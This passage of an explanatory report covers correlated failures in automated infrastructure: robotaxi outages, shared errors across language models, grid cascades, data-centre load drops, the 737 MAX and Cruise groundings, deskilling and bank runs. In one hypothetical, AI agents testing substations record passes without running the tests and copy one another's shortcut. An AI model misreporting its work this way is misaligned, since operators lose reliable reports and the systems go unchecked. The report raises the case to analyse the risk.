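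A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan is harder to classify. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). AP reported that more than 100 cars had halted, and the police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud computers, which triggered an instruction to stop in place. If so, the cars failed because they depended on one provider, and their driving models may not have been faulty. Apollo Go had still not published a cause when it returned to parts of the city four months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

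### Shared mistakes in AI models

A backup AI model from another developer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

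This matters when an operator compares two models' answers and calls in a person if they differ. If the models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the comparison misses three in five of those errors, instead of one in three. The 60% excludes questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not the chance that a backup will fail when the main model does.

Models with the same developer or architecture tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but another good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Similar training data could explain this, and so could questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, which might fool people too. The study's 60% figure can't be assumed to apply to a power grid, where the inputs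 and possible errors are very different. But the study is good evidence against assuming that two developers' models fail independently.

AI agents could also pick up faults from one another while they work, for example by copying a shortcut. Imagine that a separate agent tests the emergency settings at each of 200 substations. One agent records a pass without running the test, and the others read its log and do the same. Nothing fails that day, but all 200 substations enter the next severe storm with untested settings. An engineer who had checked the agents before they started work would have found them independent, because the shared fault developed later. Agents can copy a shortcut only if they can see one another's work, so an operator could reduce the risk by stopping them from reading one another's logs, though this would make it harder for them to cooperate.

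### The costs and benefits of monoculture

A monoculture can do harm even if no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, analysed firms that hire from the same pool of candidates and rank them using either their own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one recruiter. They proved that even when the algorithm is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, the firms can make worse hires overall than if they had all used their own recruiters.

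For example, two firms might each hire one of three candidates, two good and one weak, with a coin toss deciding which firm chooses first. A recruiter ranks the weak candidate first 10% of the time and second 20% of the time. An algorithm is better at choosing the top candidate, ranking the weak one first only 2% of the time, but it ranks the weak one second 27% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the weak candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person in the top two, which happens 29% of the time. With separate recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the weak candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, one good candidate and the weak one remain, and the other firm's recruiter prefers the weak one 20% of the time, so the weak candidate is hired 28% of the time overall. Separate recruiters do slightly better because the firm that chooses last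 gets a fresh opinion.

The firms would still switch, because adopting the algorithm lowers a firm's chance of a weak hire whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps a recruiter, the chance falls from 14% to 8%. If the rival has already switched, it falls from 14.8% to 14.5%. Once both have switched, each has a 14.5% chance, which is worse than the 14% they started with. The loss is tiny here, and with other numbers the algorithm would benefit everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed only that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions.

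Power companies face a similar conflict of interests, although the result does not apply to them directly because they do not compete for the same candidates. Each company has good reason to choose the most reliable supplier. But if they all choose the same one, they are more likely to fail together, and no single company would bear all the harm.

However, a shared supplier may be so much more reliable that the risk is worth taking. Suppose the ten electricity companies replace their control systems with a specialist's product that fails in only 0.1% of weeks. They still all fail together about once in 19 years, as with the shared update, but each company has 90% fewer failures. If the harm is proportional to the number of companies that are down, the shared product does a tenth as much harm as ten independent systems.

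Simultaneous failures may be worse than that, because companies that are all down cannot lend each other power or repair crews. If the harm rises with the square of the number that are down, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much harm as one. The shared product and the independent systems then do about the same harm overall. Whether to share a supplier therefore depends on both how often the supplier fails and how well the other companies could cover for one that failed.

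Diverse backups also cost money. NATS told the panel that it uses different software for the backups of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing a different program, integrating it and proving it safe. NATS also estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the program's capacity by hand. Even if the extra staff prevented all the losses from a failure like the one in 2023, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that expanding manual entry this far was not justified.

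A large provider can often repair a fault quickly for all its customers, as Cloudflare did by sending out one old file. Ten companies with different faults would each need a separate diagnosis. Smaller companies' failures also attract less attention, so a list of famous outages makes shared systems look worse by comparison. But a provider can repair its customers' systems remotely only while it can still reach them, and CrowdStrike's faulty update cut off that access on millions of computers.

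## How failure spreads between electricity, communications, transport and food

CrowdStrike's update crashed only the computers that received it. A power cut reaches much further, because phones, petrol stations, water pumps and shops all need electricity. Many have batteries, tanks or stocks of goods that delay the harm, so the damage depends heavily on whether engineers restore power before these run out.

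### The hours after the power fails

When mains power fails, equipment without backup power stops at once. Most traffic signals go dark. Petrol stations still have fuel in their underground tanks, but few can pump it without mains power. Shop tills, chillers and cash machines stop working. A handheld card terminal can run for hours on its own battery, but it usually needs a phone or internet connection to reach the bank.

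That connection may fail soon afterwards. British providers must give customers who rely solely on landlines at least one hour of access to emergency services during a power cut, according to the government's *Communication providers ensuring telecom services are resilient*. Across the four UK mobile operators, some masts had five days of backup power, some had 15 minutes and others had none, according to *Network and Services Resilience Guidance* (2024), a presentation by the communications regulator, Ofcom.

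About a fifth of UK mast sites can run for at least an hour without mains power, and about 5% can run for six. Even so, around two thirds of the population could probably make an emergency call during the first hour of a power cut, because emergency calls can use any operator's network. Ordinary data doesn't switch networks this way, so a shop could lose its card payments while its staff could still call an ambulance.

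Other countries have asked for longer backup power. Ofcom listed two to six hours in Norway and Finland, 12 hours at Australian sites exposed to bushfires, and a Swiss proposal for 72 hours at some sites. In its updated guidance, Ofcom sets no fixed number of hours for masts but expects about four hours at the street cabinets that serve fixed lines, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A cabinet's battery doesn't help a household whose broadband router has no power, so the service stops when the first power reserve along the route runs out.

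Food begins to spoil at about the same time. American food-safety agencies advise that a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. Water often lasts longer, because towers and hillside reservoirs can supply it by gravity until they empty. In New York City, however, gravity carries water only to roughly the sixth floor, and residents above that depend on electric pumps in their buildings.

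After a day or more, a failure in one service begins to exhaust the reserves of the others. Generators at hospitals, telephone exchanges and waterworks need diesel, and tankers can deliver it only if a depot can pump it and someone can take the order. Shops without working chillers cannot accept fresh food, even if lorries can still deliver it. Repair crews need phones to coordinate their work, so power may take longer to restore if mobile masts have stopped working.

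Nobody has much experience of the later stages of a long blackout. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues wrote *What happens during a blackout*, a study of long outages for the German parliament, when recent blackouts in Europe and North America had lasted no more than a week. In 2017 Hurricane Maria left parts of Puerto Rico without power for most of a year, but it also wrecked roads and phone masts, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the loss of electricity alone.

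### How one loss leads to the next

A cascade spreads through a power grid because electricity immediately takes another route when a line fails. Suppose four parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 70 MW each. If one fails, the other three carry 93 MW each and stay in service. If the four lines carry 80 MW each instead, the failure of one raises the load on the other three to 107 MW each. A relay then disconnects one of them, the load on the last two rises to 160 MW each, and both are disconnected too.

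Operators therefore try to run a grid so that it can lose any one line safely. The danger is greatest after the first loss, before they have rebalanced the flows. In the example with 70 MW on each line, a second failure during that time would leave two lines carrying 140 MW each.

Unlike a cascade caused by overload, a cascade between networks doesn't require load to shift from one part to another. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example with power stations and the computer servers that control them. One station fails, and the servers it supplied stop. Other stations that relied on those servers shut down, which stops more servers, until more than half the system has failed.

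Buldyrev and colleagues (2009) had already modelled this idea mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their model has two networks of equal size, in which nodes are linked at random and have k links on average. Every node has a partner in the other network, and if one fails, so does the other. To keep working, a node must also belong to the main connected group in its own network, much as a power station must be connected to the grid to supply a city.

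When random damage destroys some nodes in the first network, a share p survives. Some survivors are cut off from the main group and fail, along with their partners in the second network. Those losses isolate other nodes in the second network, which fail and bring down their partners in the first. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

Let S be the share of nodes still working at the end. A working node must have survived the original damage, which has probability p. It must also have a link to the main group, and so must its partner. With random links, the chance that a node has no link to a group of size S is e^(−kS), so

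S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

For a single network the bracket is not squared, because the network does not depend on a partner. The equation then has a solution above zero whenever p is greater than 1/k. The squared version has one only when p is at least about 2.46/k, so the paired networks need nearly two and a half times as many survivors.

If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but a pair of linked networks collapses when the first has lost 39%. The collapse is abrupt. In the pair, 56% of each network still works after the first loses 30% of its nodes, and 37% still works after it loses 38%. At 39% nothing works, whereas a single network with the same damage would still have 54% of its nodes in the connected core. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also describes linked networks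 as collapsing suddenly and isolated ones as declining continuously.

A single network with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, usually withstands random damage better than one whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. Buldyrev and colleagues found the reverse in their model of linked networks, which become more fragile as the number of links varies more from node to node. This is because a hub can fail when it depends on a poorly connected node in the other network.

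Real services are less fragile than this model. A mast with a battery keeps working for a time after its power supply fails, and a power station can often continue at its last setting when it loses contact with the control room. The model has no batteries, repairs or operators, and every node depends completely on exactly one other. If only a few nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again.

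The power engineer Paul Hines and colleagues have also objected that such models follow connections instead of electrical flows, so they can misidentify the weak points. In 2017 Mert Korkali, Hines and others compared a model of this type with more realistic ones of a grid and its communications network. In all but the most extreme case, closer links made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications network to rebalance the grid during a cascade. The figure of 2.46/k is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a real grid could survive. The model is more useful as a warning that two networks that look sturdy when engineers test them separately can still collapse together.

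### The silent alarm of August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began with overgrown trees and a failure of ordinary software. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the software failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. Measurements kept arriving on the operators' screens, but no alarms sounded, and the system could not warn the operators that the alarm program had failed.

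The main server failed at 14:41, and the software automatically moved its programs to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, which caused the backup to fail 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, whose alarms were still frozen.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major power lines touched trees and disconnected while carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. This was partly a common-cause failure, because the company had let trees grow too tall along all three routes. The failures also cascaded to some extent, because the second line carried more current after the first failed, which made it heat up and sag further.

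Callers from neighbouring grids and FirstEnergy's own field staff reported signs of trouble, but the operators did not connect the reports. Meanwhile, power shifted to smaller lines, which overloaded and tripped one after another. At 16:05:57 another major line, from Sammis to Star, disconnected, and the failure began to spread beyond northern Ohio.

Protective relays then made the blackout spread faster. Many relays detect a short circuit when a line's voltage divided by its current is low. A healthy line with a heavy load and a low voltage can give a similar reading, so relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected lines that had no fault. The Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but greatly enlarged and accelerated it. If the relays had not disconnected them, the lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, and people might have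 had time to act.

At 16:10:38 northern Ohio lost its last major link to the east. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to travel around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700. Over the next few minutes the north-eastern grid split into separate pieces, and at least 265 power plants shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

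Working alarms might have prevented most of the blackout, though they could not have kept the trees off the lines. An hour passed between the loss of the first line and the loss of Sammis–Star. The Task Force judged that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour might have stopped the cascade. The area had no system to do this automatically, and the operators did not know they needed to do it themselves.

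The same failure gives some evidence against the strict dependence in Buldyrev's model. FirstEnergy also twice lost the program that adjusts its power stations' output, for about a quarter of an hour each time. The stations kept running without instructions, and the Task Force found no sign that the loss contributed to the blackout. Far more harm came from the operators not knowing the state of the grid.

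### Data centres that leave together

Automated systems can also disturb a grid by suddenly removing demand. Generators then produce more power than is being used, so the grid's frequency rises, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Nearby data centres then switched to their own backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

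NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how two sensible precautions combined to produce this. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Most faults on power lines are brief, so the controls automatically reconnected the line to check whether the fault had cleared. They tried three times from each end, but the fault was permanent, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and relays cleared the fault correctly every time.

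Data centres use batteries or flywheels to protect their computers from such voltage dips. Some systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours.

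The drop in demand did not cause any customers to lose power. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against the normal 60, and settled within about four minutes, while operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage. Still, they had not expected a correlated failure on this scale. They had planned for the sudden loss of one large power station, but not for the loss of many buildings that followed the same rule.

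A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, and engineers from the local utility, Dominion. A conductor had pulled loose from its fitting on another high-voltage line, and about 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. Around a minute later, a further 1,099 MW did the same. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its grid and more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area.

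The 2026 event differed in kind from the 2024 one because it had a second wave. According to PJM, voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and the high voltage then caused the others to disconnect. The first wave was therefore a common-cause failure, and the second was a short cascade. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour. A longer cascade is possible because high voltage can also disconnect power stations, as it did in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

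Engineers disagree about what the data centres did wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called them "too sensitive" to voltage and thought they were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that two uncoordinated protection schemes caused the 2024 event. Savalia added that companies had copied the same designs across campuses, so their equipment tripped together.

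Savalia works for a company that would have to pay for changes, but the 2024 record supports this account, since most of the demand stayed connected through two deep dips and disconnected on the third. The cause in 2026 is less certain. In Dominion's timeline, the first big loss came a few seconds after the line had reconnected to the fault for the third time, which would fit a counting rule, but PJM attributed the loss more generally to how the data centres respond to voltage dips. A change of settings might prevent much of the next loss if counting is the main problem, but if the equipment cannot tolerate the dips at all, some owners would have to replace it.

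Other large users of electricity behave similarly. NERC (2026) reviewed cryptocurrency mines that reduced their demand during faults that relays had cleared normally. *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026) lists losses of large loads after faults in Texas since 2023. Three of these losses each involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors. So the problem is not specific to AI, and the devices that disconnected the Virginia data centres followed fixed rules. AI matters here mainly because it is a reason so many data centres are being built.

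The growth of large computing loads could make the next event bigger. PJM (2026) counted about 10 GW of these loads on its grid and forecast up to 30 GW more by 2030. A fault lowers voltage mainly nearby, so how closely the new sites cluster matters more than their total load. Two clusters in northern Virginia can already draw a combined total of about 6.4 GW if both peak at once. In November 2026, PJM and NERC each sent the federal energy regulator proposals for such loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

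### What stops a cascade

When demand exceeds generation, cutting off some customers can keep a grid from collapsing. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American grids generally began doing this automatically when frequency fell to about 59.3 Hz, and they had to be able to shed at least 25 to 30% of demand in steps. Cleveland and Akron lacked a separate, optional system that cut off customers when voltage was low.

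Load shedding works only if it acts faster than the other automatic protections. On 14 August 2003 it cut more than 10,600 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, but large parts of both still lost power. The Task Force found that many generators had settings that disconnected them before load shedding could balance supply and demand. Operators also have to choose carefully which customers to cut. During the Texas storm of 2021, some of the cuts disconnected gas facilities that supplied the power stations.

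A cascade can also stop when the grid breaks apart. In 2003 relays disconnected long lines between Pennsylvania and New York early in the power surge, which helped to shield the areas to the south and west. Another break along Lake Superior protected the far north-west of Ontario. But a separated section of the grid, called an island, has to balance its own supply and demand, and the island around Cleveland failed even after shedding about 1,750 MW of demand. The Task Force also simulated systems that would have split the grid deliberately, and concluded that they would not have worked that day.

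Batteries and stocks keep a service running for a time after another service it depends on fails. A phone mast with a four-hour battery, for example, keeps working through a three-hour power cut. The main obstacle is cost. Ofcom estimated that one hour of backup at every UK mast would cost £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion, or roughly £13 to £26 per resident.

If every phone mast had the same four-hour backup battery, a five-hour power cut would shut down nearly all of them at about the same time. With a mix of shorter- and longer-lasting batteries, some masts would fail sooner, but the rest could keep carrying emergency calls and helping repair crews coordinate.

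## When operators stop trusting the automation

A service can also disappear because operators or regulators lose confidence in its automation and switch it off. They often lose confidence before the public does, because they hear about faults first. They can also do more about it than customers can. For example, a regulator that stops trusting a robotaxi company can take all its cars off the road in an afternoon.

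### How a precaution becomes a shortage

An employer can suspend a lorry driver who causes a crash and keep the other lorries running. If software causes the crash, every lorry running it may have the same fault. Until investigators find the cause, nobody can show that the other lorries are safe, so the operator may withdraw them all. Customers then lose a service that was mostly working, which may do more harm than the fault itself.

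A second failure is usually much more persuasive than the first. Suppose that after one plane crash, a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the aircraft's design is to blame. The fleet would have a crash about once in ten years if the design were sound, and about twice a year if it were faulty. If another crash follows within five months, the chance that the design is to blame rises to 78%. The regulator could therefore switch from waiting to imposing a total ban overnight without panicking.

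The size of the shortage depends on spare capacity. Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of a region's generating capacity, which totals 115% of demand. They all use the same control software, and each would have to shut down its power stations to check it. One company can do this safely, because the other nine can still supply 103.5% of demand. If two do it at once, supply falls to 92% and some customers lose power, even though no station has failed.

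### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a falsely high reading made it push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could correct this with a switch, but when they released it, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds later. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

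A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure, and the fleet kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days because nobody could show that it was safe. The FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe, and waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site pointed to a link between the accidents.

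The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 Max for 20 months, the longest grounding of any jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). Boeing had built 450 of the jets but could not deliver them (Business Traveler USA, 2020, *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max*). By September 2020, the company had lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

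The FAA's review covered more than the repair of MCAS. It took over 60,000 hours and listed seven safety issues, including a very unlikely fault in the flight-control computers that had played no part in either crash but would have required pilots to react quickly. Once people distrust a system, they look for faults well beyond the one that alarmed them, so a suspension can last much longer than the original repair takes.

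The FAA also had to restore confidence in itself. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes partly on the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight". European regulators did their own extended review of the design and published a summary in January 2021. The FAA decided to inspect each newly built aircraft in person instead of leaving this to Boeing, and its head flew a 737 MAX during a safety test. FlightGlobal's *Questions remain after the Boeing 737 Max’s ungrounding* doubted whether airlines could convince passengers. The aircraft has since returned to ordinary service around the world, so a long withdrawal need not destroy public confidence permanently.

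### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did not recover from an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw the person in front of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Grounds Robotaxi Fleet After California Suspension* (2023), the robotaxi braked hard but ran the person over. It then tried to pull over for safety and drove another 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath.

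California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds: the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the DMV accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. The accusation mattered beyond that accident because regulators depend heavily on a company's own records to judge whether the rest of its fleet is safe. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

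Cruise never restarted that service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Lost trust was probably not the only reason, since General Motors had lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, before the suspension. The shortage was mild for passengers because they could take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo. Waymo's cars used different software and kept running, so regulators' distrust did not spread to every robotaxi.

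### Why manual fallback decays

A shutdown does less harm if people can take over the work, but good automation gives them little practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines this problem in industrial plants. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing back and forth. Operators who have spent years watching automatic controls may perform like beginners and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. They also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

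Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant can often run it by hand because they used to, but later generations will not have that experience. A manual fallback that worked when the automation was new could therefore fail 30 years later, even if the written procedure had not changed.

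Bainbridge's argument rests mostly on reasoning and earlier laboratory work, but more recent measurements come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

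The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine almost twice as many people as before, so both the patients and the workload changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have been at least as high as the old rate. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

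*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

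Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may fade once people get used to working without it. A control room whose automation has just failed is more like the Polish case, because its staff were relying on the automation minutes earlier. The staff may also have had far less practice working without automation than the Polish doctors, who still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

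But colonoscopy is a visual search by one doctor, while control-room operators work in teams, with alarms, written procedures and often simulator training. The medical evidence makes some loss of performance plausible in a control room, but it can't show how large the loss would be. Operators are also limited by how fast they can work by hand. When the British flight-planning system failed in 2023, staff could not have entered plans manually as fast as the program handled them, however much they had practised.

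### Too little trust and too much

The best-known evidence on whether people abandon automation too readily comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. The participants forecast either how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then bet a small bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly chose whether each participant would first see results from the model, the person, both or neither.

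People made larger errors than the model at both tasks, by 15–29% for students and 90–97% for airline passengers. Yet in all four studies, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants who had seen only their own results were not significantly less confident in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

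The ESRB relied on this kind of finding when it warned that a visible error could start a rush away from an algorithm's advice. Later work suggests the finding is less general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the 2015 result with a 2019 paper in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. The meta-analysis found that people tend to favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Forecasting electricity demand would probably meet both conditions.

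The kind of mistake also matters. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that obvious errors put people off algorithms more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, people avoided a person who had made an obvious mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. An operator might therefore tolerate a forecast that is slightly wrong every day but reject one that predicts no demand at all on a winter evening, even if the small daily errors cost more.

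None of these experiments involved people responsible for an essential service. Operators may have a better reason to judge software more harshly than colleagues, because the same software fault may exist at every site, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one shift. That reason did not apply to the participants in the 2015 studies, who were choosing between two forecasters whose accuracy many of them had just seen.

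Operators can also trust automation too much and intervene too late. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio worked for well over an hour without realising that their alarm program had stalled.

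The same operators can trust a system too much and then too little. After it has worked well for years, they may stop checking it, so a fault grows until it is obvious. They may then switch the system off when they have the least practice in doing its work.

### When to switch off

A precautionary shutdown makes sense if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Suppose a program that schedules power stations makes a strange error. If the fault is serious, it has a 1% chance each day of causing a blackout that would cost £1 billion, an average loss of £10 million a day. Scheduling by hand wastes £2 million a day in fuel, so the operator should switch to it if the chance that the fault is serious is above 20%.

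If the staff are out of practice, manual scheduling might also carry a 0.5% daily chance of the same blackout. That adds £5 million a day to the cost of switching and raises the threshold to 70%. An operator whose staff have lost their skills may therefore have to keep running a program it no longer trusts.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A parked aircraft or robotaxi is safe, so the FAA could halt flights across the United States during a network fault in November 2026. Stopping Cruise's cars was an easy decision by this standard, because passengers had other ways to travel and the DMV had reason to doubt the company's evidence.

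Grounding the 737 MAX was also right, and there was a good case for doing it after the first crash. By then the FAA had found an unsafe condition in every aircraft of the type. It relied on pilots to handle the fault, though one crew had just failed to do so. The agency could not have known that another crash would follow within five months, but its reluctance to ground the fleet protected airlines and Boeing more than passengers.

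Operators cannot shut down a power grid while engineers investigate a fault, because hospitals and homes still need electricity. Stopping a fuel pipeline, as Colonial did in 2021, may protect the equipment but leaves customers dependent on the fuel already in tanks. In such services, a complete shutdown can easily do more harm than a rare fault or one limited to a single site.

Operators can sometimes withdraw only part of a system. The DMV let Cruise keep testing its cars with a safety driver. The ten electricity companies with the same software could take turns checking it, and nobody would lose power. But if each check took two days, the last company would run the suspect software for 18 days before its turn came. Taking turns is a good plan if the fault is unlikely to cause a failure within three weeks, but a poor one if an attacker is already exploiting the fault.

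## What bank runs and market crashes show about panic

Customers acting together can bring down a bank in two days, although they have no power to ground an aircraft or suspend a company's permit. Economists have studied bank runs for decades and have used models to explain how sensible people can cause a sound bank to fail. Market crashes are a useful comparison because computers do much of the selling.

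### A bank with 100 depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000, reprinted from 1983) showed that the service a bank provides also exposes it to runs. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates this with a small bank. In the example, with the amounts multiplied by 100 here, 100 people each have $100. They can invest in a project that pays $200 after two years but returns only the original $100 if they stop after one. A quarter of them will need their money after one year, and nobody knows in advance who.

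A bank can pool the money to protect people who turn out to need theirs early. It pays $128 to anyone who withdraws after one year and $181 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 people who need money withdraw early, the bank sells $3,200 of its $10,000 in investments. The remaining $6,800 doubles to $13,600, which is enough to pay the other 75 people $181 each. Cautious people prefer this to investing alone, because they gain $28 if they need the money early and give up only $19 if they don't.

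The bank gets into trouble if people who could wait also withdraw. When 56 people withdraw, those who wait still get almost $129 each, slightly more than those who withdrew. When 57 withdraw, those who wait get less than $126 and would have done better to withdraw. By the 79th withdrawal, the bank has nothing left to sell. A depositor who expects more than about 56% of the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if every loan the bank has made is good.

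Both calm and a run can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects calm, only 25 people withdraw and the bank keeps its promises. If everyone expects a run, all 100 try to withdraw, the first 78 get $128 each, and the other 22 share $16.

Depositors' expectations must change a great deal for a run to start. Diamond argues that this takes an event that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story about a bank's losses could be enough, even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other readers to act on it.

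Real runs do not always start from doubts about a bank. A Cato Institute article objects that the theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites the argument that in 1933 people expected President Roosevelt to devalue the dollar, so they withdrew money from banks they considered sound to get gold. The 1933 run still fits part of the theory, since gold reserves were limited and people who came late risked getting none. But people who queue for cash have not necessarily lost faith in their bank, and after a long card outage they may simply need to buy food.

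### Private doubts and public news

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the same bank can have either a calm year or a run, so the model cannot predict which will happen. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin reduced this ambiguity in their late-1990s work on currency crises, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied their method to bank runs in 2005. The method, known as global games, assumes that each person has slightly different information about how strong the bank is.

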